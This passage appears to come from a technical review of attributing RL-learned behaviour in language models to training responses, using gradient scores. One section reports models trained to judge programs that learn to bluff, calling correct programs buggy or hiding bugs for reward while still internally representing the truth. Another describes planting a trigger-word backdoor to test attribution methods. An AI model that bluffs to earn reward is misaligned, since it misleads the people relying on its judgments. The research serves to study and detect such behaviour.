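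The table gives results for several payoffs. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen called 66% of buggy programs buggy and 80% of correct programs correct. The figures for Phi were 65% and 74%.

| Model | *pr*/*b* | Buggy called buggy, step 10 | Buggy called buggy, end | Correct called correct, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen | 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| Qwen | 2.00 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
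| Qwen | 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% |
| Qwen, buggy programs only | 1.25 | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Phi | 0.95 | 39% | 3% | 100% |
| Phi | 1.25 | 42% | 49% | 94% |
| Phi | 2.00 | 55% | 66% | 78% |
| Phi | 3.00 | 72% | 87% | 52% |

In the run with only buggy programs, Bottman and Oblomkov removed the supposed cause of the dip. Honesty rose from the start and reached 92% after 10 steps, compared with 26% when the training data included correct programs. Each batch also contained about twice as many buggy programs as before, but the formula implies that this alone would not have prevented the dip. Doubling $W_t$ would halve κ to 0.46, and 1.14 is still below 1.46.

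The same run shows influence in the opposite direction. The model was not trained on correct programs, but within 30 steps it went from calling 80% of them correct to calling none correct.

This second side effect limits how generously one can reward honesty. If *s*′ is the coupling that carries updates on buggy programs over to correct ones, the model should start to call correct programs buggy when

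$$\tilde p\,\frac{r}{b} > 1 + \frac{c\,W_o}{s'\,b\,W_t}$$

For both models, the measured couplings imply that this ceiling is at a *pr*/*b* of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the models ended up calling correct programs correct about as often as before. At a ratio of 3, one model did so only 45% of the time and the other 52%. These runs support a ceiling, but it could be anywhere between 2 and 3. Avoiding the early dip requires a ratio of at least about 2.1, so in theory almost no payoff avoids both problems.

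Bottman and Oblomkov studied the dip in more detail using logic puzzles, where the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. In five runs, 1 + κ fell to $\tilde p r/b$ between steps 11 and 18, but honesty in the training samples kept falling until steps 29 to 34. Part of the delay came from Adam, which continues to apply gradients from earlier batches. When they accounted for this momentum, they predicted the turning point only 4 to 8 steps too early.

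The puzzles also show that a rising success rate can restore honesty. At a ratio of 0.95, bluffing initially earns more reward, but all four runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty because the model became better at producing valid proofs. Another four runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the probability fixed at the initial success rate whether or not the proofs were valid, and honesty collapsed in all four.

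The collapsed models still represented the right answer internally. A simple classifier fitted to the model's activations before reinforcement learning could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, correctly ranking a pair with one of each kind 92% to 99% of the time. This supports describing the behaviour as bluffing, since the model had not lost the distinction.

Bottman and Oblomkov both measured the influence and manipulated it, so their evidence is stronger than the evidence for the search agents. They also used gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of the output-layer approximation. But they averaged the influence over programs and measured it only at the verdict, so their results do not show which tokens in a counterexample matter. Their models gave the verdict first. In a model that reasons before answering, the influence could be spread over many more tokens. Each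 code run also used a single random seed, including the run without correct programs.

### A correct step before a wrong answer

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, illustrate how GRPO can penalize a correct step because the final answer is wrong. Two responses to a word problem both begin by letting *x* be the number of apples. One correctly multiplies 5 by 3 and answers 15, while the other adds the numbers and answers 8. If these two responses form the group, their advantages are +1 and −1, so the same opening is both rewarded and penalized. The example simplifies patterns from the researchers' training runs and does not show actual responses.

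Jiang and colleagues' calculation that the two effects cancel exactly ignores the division by response length in their loss. If the correct response has 60 tokens and the incorrect one 40, each token of the shared opening gets a weight of 1/60 − 1/40, or about −0.008. The opening therefore becomes less probable, although it is equally useful in both responses. If the incorrect response were longer than the correct one, the opening would become more probable.

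The study combines GRPO with distillation, in which a teacher model provides target probabilities for every token. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that also sees the correct solution. At each token, the researchers measured the inner product between the distillation gradient and the GRPO gradient. In an incorrect response, a negative value usually means distillation would make the token more probable while GRPO would make it less probable.

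The signals conflicted at 54.9% of tokens in four incorrect responses and at 44.3% in four correct responses to the same prompts. Penalties on sound steps could explain part of the difference. But the high rate in correct responses suggests that much of the conflict has other causes, such as the teacher assigning higher probability to a different wording.

This measurement compares two training signals at the same token, so it does not measure how one response influences another. Jiang and colleagues inferred that influence from the shared opening.

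Their single-update test is also hard to reconcile with the first-order theory. They chose 30 correct responses and compared a GRPO step, a distillation step and a step that combined the two. At tokens where the signals conflicted, the average log-probability rose by 0.00073 with GRPO and by 0.00003 with distillation, but fell by 0.00024 with the combination. For a small plain gradient step, the combined change should be a weighted average of the separate changes, so it should also be positive. An optimizer such as Adam could produce the fall because its steps don't combine in this way. The fall is therefore not good evidence that the conflict at those tokens made them less probable.

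In this study, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on school-level word problems. The reward collapsed at step 221 with an equal mixture of GRPO and distillation, and at step 412 with GRPO alone, so the teacher can't be the only cause. When they removed the teacher's signal at every conflicting token, training remained stable for all 500 steps.

That intervention manipulates the conflict, but it also rescales both signals, which could account for the stability. Another version only reduces the teacher's weight at conflicting tokens. In a 100-step comparison, it gave the highest reward when that weight depended only weakly on the conflict, ranging from 38% of its maximum when the signals pointed in opposite directions to 62% when they agreed completely.

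## Tests in which the cause was planted

Nobody has a list of the training responses that caused the failures in safety training, search agents and program checking, so nobody can check whether gradient scores identify the right ones. For *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, an independent researcher planted a behaviour in a model, recorded which responses had taught it, and tested several standard attribution methods on this known case. The researcher released the test as a tool called BehaviorTrace.

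### A nonsense word and its reply

The planted behaviour was to reply "QZXBT" to prompts that contain the word "frobnitz". The researcher first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 10 examples of this exchange for 200 supervised steps, then ran 1,000 GRPO steps, each with 4 prompts and 4 responses per prompt. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the responses were eligible for a bonus reward of 8 and received it if they contained "QZXBT". About 1,400 to 1,500 of the 16,000 responses in each run got the bonus, and a good attribution method should find them.

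Three runs that differed only in random seed all produced the behaviour. On 20 new prompts containing "frobnitz", the trained models replied with "QZXBT" 100%, 40% and 70% of the time.

To check that the boosted responses taught the behaviour, the researcher removed them and trained again. The share of prompts that drew the planted reply fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds (seven, three and six prompts out of 20). Removing an equal number of randomly chosen other responses did not change the share on any seed. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because so few prompts were involved, but the contrast with random removal is clear.

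This check used an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus lasted throughout training. It shows that such bonuses can cause the behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much of the behaviour in the main runs came from the first 200 steps. The supervised examples also contributed. On the first seed, the model still gave the planted reply to about 65% of prompts after the boosted responses were gone.

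### Finding the right training steps

The first test used one gradient per training step. Each method compared this gradient with a target, the gradient for producing "QZXBT", and used the comparison to rank the responses. If n responses had received the bonus, the researcher took the n top-ranked responses and calculated what share of them had received it.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
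|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the target | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracIn, summed over checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Simplified TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Gradient size, no target | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random choice from all steps | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Random choice from early steps | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

Cosine similarity scored more than four times as high as a random choice from the whole run. But ranking steps by the size of their gradient, which contains no information about "QZXBT", did about as well and beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds.

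Gradient size works here because the steps with random bonuses tended to have larger gradients. The bonuses made rewards differ within groups that might otherwise have contributed nothing to the update. Any method that favours large gradients will find the steps with bonuses, whatever behaviour is being studied.

An even simpler rule, picking responses at random from the early steps, would have beaten all the methods, with scores of 0.472, 0.468 and 0.432. It would have required knowing only that the bonuses came early. When the researcher restricted the comparison to the early steps, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. The methods had little room to do better, because all 16 responses in a step shared one gradient and therefore one score, so even a perfect ranking of the steps would have reached only 0.55 to 0.58.

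Cancellation may have made the target even less useful. Half the responses were eligible for the bonus and 43% to 47% of the early responses got it, so roughly 86% to 94% of the early responses must have contained "QZXBT". In a group where all four responses contain it and two get the bonus, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 if the other rewards are equal. The rewards and penalties on "QZXBT" then largely cancel. The group still produces a gradient from the other words in its responses, but that gradient does little to make the planted reply more likely.

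### Finding the right responses

Computing a separate gradient for each response avoids the problem of shared scores. The training logs did not contain the text of the original responses, so the researcher generated new ones from each model at step 100. The test also became easier, because a method now had to take two responses to the same prompt and rank the one that contained "QZXBT" above the one that did not, which a simple text search could do perfectly. Random ranking would score 0.5 on this measure.

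Fluency (the average log-probability of a response's tokens) did at least as well as every gradient method tested on the same responses. On the third seed, fluency scored 0.724, gradient size 0.721 and the best directional score 0.669. By step 100, between 82% and 93% of responses contained the planted reply. Responses without it were therefore improbable under the model, and a method could identify them from their low probability alone.

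The researcher then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict. For the directional score, the target was the difference between the gradients of two sentences that were identical except that one contained "QZXBT" and the other a neutral word. The results, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
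| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

Gradient direction worked on two seeds and gradient size worked on two, with one seed in common. No seed met the standard the researcher had set before the experiment, which required direction to clearly beat both chance and gradient size, with a sufficiently narrow confidence interval.

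When the researcher generated another set of responses from the same seed 1 model, the directional score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is compatible with chance. The researcher concludes that confidence intervals from a single set of samples understate the uncertainty, but this pair of results is weak evidence for that. If the second estimate is about as uncertain as the first, they differ by only 1.8 standard errors, which could easily be sampling error around a weak signal. The gap between seeds 0 and 2 is harder to explain as sampling error, and a study with only one seed could have reported either success or failure.

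### The signal in single tokens

The gradient of the planted reply alone gave the most consistent result. The researcher compared it with two targets, the gradient of "QZXBT" where it occurred in the model's real responses and a gradient from an artificial response that began with "QZXBT".

| Seed | Cosine with target from real responses | Cosine with artificial target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.230 | −0.027 |
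| 1 | +0.114 | +0.002 |
| 2 | +0.295 | −0.111 |

The choice of target evidently matters a great deal. With the artificial target, an attribution method would have found no connection on two seeds and a negative connection on the third, even though both gradients were for the same word. NTHR and THR avoid this problem because they compare tokens with correct responses that the model has just sampled.

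The output-layer approximation rarely gives a negative coupling between two occurrences of one token, because their hidden states would have to point in opposing directions. The negative value here may therefore mean that the rest of the network reversed the sign, although interactions between the pieces of a multi-token word could have contributed.

Averaging over a whole response hides this signal. Suppose a response has 100 tokens whose gradients are equally long and point in unrelated directions. Their sum is 10 times as long as a single gradient, so if the planted token's gradient has a cosine of 0.23 with the target and the others have a cosine of zero, the whole response has a cosine of only 0.023. The true figure may be lower still, because the model had already learned the behaviour, and a token it predicts confidently has a short gradient that adds little to the sum.

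The token result shows that two gradients for the same word in similar contexts point in similar directions, much as the coupling formula predicts, but not that token scores can find the responses that taught the word. All three runs also used the same nonsense word, which makes attribution easier. In this model, the input embedding and the output layer share one matrix, so changes to a rare word are concentrated in weights that few other words affect. Flattery or evasiveness would be spread over many common words, and it is unknown whether a token-level signal would remain.

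### Filtering responses by their gradients

Other researchers have used attribution scores to choose training data and judged the scores by whether the model improves. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach for PPO. Its method scores every item in a batch (a single action in a game or a whole response from a language model), discards some or all of the items with negative scores and trains on the rest.

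The target is the direction that the batch itself suggests will increase reward. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the log-probability of item *k* and $A_k$ its advantage. If one leaves aside PPO's additional loss terms, the score at the start of a round is proportional to

$$A_k \sum_j A_j \langle g_k, g_j\rangle$$

where *j* runs over the whole batch, including *k*. This is the cross term from the first-order formula plus the item's effect on itself. The filter therefore works like a majority vote, since it discards items whose updates oppose the combined update of the others. The vote is only as good as the batch. In a driving game, removing low-scoring items made the model worse in a round where ordinary training was also failing.

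In six games and control tasks, training with the filter matched the best performance of ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Discarding a similar number of items at random gave worse results than ordinary training, so the scores must contain useful information.

In one small grid game, Hu and colleagues could also check what was wrong with the lowest-scoring items. They estimated the true advantages from many plays of the game and found that these items' advantages often had the wrong sign, so the algorithm was rewarding moves away from the goal and penalizing moves towards it. This is better evidence for the scores than a faster run, because they found the error without using the gradients.

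They then trained GPT-Neo-2.7B to write less toxic text. The filter discarded about half the responses, and training surpassed the ordinary method in fewer than half as many rounds, so the total running time fell to about a quarter.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) adapted the idea to reasoning problems. Its method, I-PPO, takes its target from written solutions in a validation set instead of from the batch. It scores each response by the inner product between the response's PPO gradient and the gradient for imitating those solutions. It then drops responses with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. If only two responses remain, with scores of 0.003 and 0.001, their weights are 1.5 and 0.5.

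The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, over 8 sampled answers per problem:

| Model | GRPO | PPO | I-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 61.3 | 62.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.1 | 59.1 | 69.9 |
| Phi-3-4B | 68.9 | 67.7 | 73.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 51.1 | 55.7 | 68.3 |

The gains over PPO range from 5.7 to 12.6 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose only from 85.5% to 86.0%, so most of the improvement came from solving the same problems more reliably. Across three datasets, five models and three measures, Shu and colleagues found a significant improvement in 36 of 45 comparisons. However, they calculated the uncertainty from five evaluations of each trained model, which leaves out the variation between training runs.

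Unlike ordinary PPO, I-PPO also has access to written solutions during reinforcement learning. Imitating those solutions directly alongside PPO might have given a similar gain, but the published comparisons don't test this. They also don't control for gradient size. The scores are inner products instead of cosines, so a response with a longer gradient gets a larger weight even if its direction is no better. A random filter and a version without the weights both did worse than the full method, but neither comparison separates the effect of direction from that of size.

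To find out what the filter removes, Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o label the reasoning in responses with correct answers. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, GPT-4o flagged the reasoning as faulty or incomplete in 27.5% of responses with negative scores and 13.7% of those with positive scores. The filter therefore tends to keep responses with sounder reasoning, but GPT-4o found no fault in more than 70% of the correct responses it rejected.

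Most of the flagged responses had skipped steps. One rejected response gave 21 dogs for a shop with 14 cats and a 2:3 ratio of cats to dogs, which is correct and easy to follow. Responses with positive scores often used small, explicit steps and put the final answer on a separate line in the required format. Written solutions tend to look like this too, so the score may partly measure how closely a response matches their style.

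### Token scores for toxic text

Supervised training is a useful contrast because its text is fixed. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues looked for the text that makes language models toxic. They first scored whole documents with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a training example had more weight. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents and retraining Pythia-160M reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably less fluent.

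They had more success with token scores. For each token, they calculated

$$S = -(\bar g_{\text{toxic}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L$$

where *L* is the loss on that token and the two averages are gradients for producing toxic and harmless text. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the loss changes steeply. Subtracting the harmless average removes much of the influence of common words and punctuation, which had scored highly for both kinds of text. The method selects about 2% of all training tokens, favouring documents with many high scores, and trains the model to make those tokens less probable.

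With Pythia-410M, the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 57.5% to 8.5%. Coalson and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately:

| Training of Pythia-410M | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5% |
| Selected tokens penalized | 8.5% |
| Selected tokens ignored | 26.3% |
| Tokens from simpler influence scores penalized | 43.4% |

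The improvement depended on both the scores used to choose tokens and what training did with those tokens. The same penalty did far less when the tokens were chosen with simpler scores. But much of the improvement also came from the penalty, since ignoring the selected tokens instead of penalizing them left three times as many prompts with a toxic continuation.

The target again came from text that showed the behaviour, and single tokens again gave a clearer signal than long passages. The behaviour here was real and spread over many words, but the method relied on tens of thousands of labelled examples, and the training text did not change as the model learned.

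### Whether better training means correct attribution

A filter can improve training even if most of the responses it discards are harmless. Suppose 30 of 100 responses are harmful and a filter discards 50, of which 20 are harmful. The share of harmful responses falls from 30% to 20%, which may well help the model, even though the filter wrongly discarded 30 harmless responses. Someone who used the same scores to explain where a harmful behaviour came from would be wrong about most of the responses they identified.

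In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this difference directly. For two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, they chose 100 random subsets of the training data, retrained 32 times without each one, and measured the average effect. They calculated the rank correlation between these effects and the scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores ranked the effects perfectly.

| Score | Correlation, Ant | Data needed, Ant | Correlation, HalfCheetah | Data needed, HalfCheetah |
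|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local score, as in Hu and colleagues | 0.06 | 86% | 0.14 | 58% |
| RL-IF | 0.19 | 75% | 0.22 | 45% |

The "data needed" columns compare how much data was needed to match ordinary PPO in separate training runs that used each score as a filter. On Ant, the local score's correlation was indistinguishable from zero (standard error 0.10), but filtering by that score still reduced the data needed by 14%.

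The local score fails here partly because it measures only the immediate effect of an update, while the test measured the effect after two rounds. Liu and colleagues designed RL-IF to track an update's effect through later updates. It predicted the effects of removal better and was also better for filtering, which suggests that accurate attribution helps. But a correlation of 0.22 leaves about 95% of the variance in ranks unexplained.

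Scores can be much more accurate in simple settings. In a small grid game, the researchers removed single items and found a correlation of 0.54 for the local score and 0.69 for the full version of RL-IF. They did not run a removal test on a language model.

The benefit from filtering also varies between experiments. When Liu and colleagues repeated the toxicity task with GPT-Neo-2.7B, training with the local filter was only slightly faster than ordinary training, whereas Hu and colleagues had reported a fourfold saving. Liu and colleagues used smaller batches, trained only a small set of added parameters and discarded far fewer responses. Training with their own filter was more than three times as fast as ordinary training.

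When Coalson and colleagues used different models to choose the tokens for supervised training, any two selections shared only 40% to 52% of their tokens (2% would be expected by chance), yet toxicity scores showed that the trained models were about equally free of toxicity. Toxic text may be so common that many selections are adequate, in which case we could not tell from a good result that a particular set of tokens was the cause.

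A stricter test for language models would start with a planted cause, remove the responses with the highest scores and retrain on several seeds. The control would remove the same number of other responses with similar gradient sizes and fluency. GRPO complicates this test because each response's advantage depends on the other responses in its group, which is why Shu and colleagues chose PPO. If the four responses in a group have rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0, removing the first also changes the other three advantages from −0.58 to zero. A gradient score for the first response includes only the effect of its own update, not the effect of changing the other three advantages.
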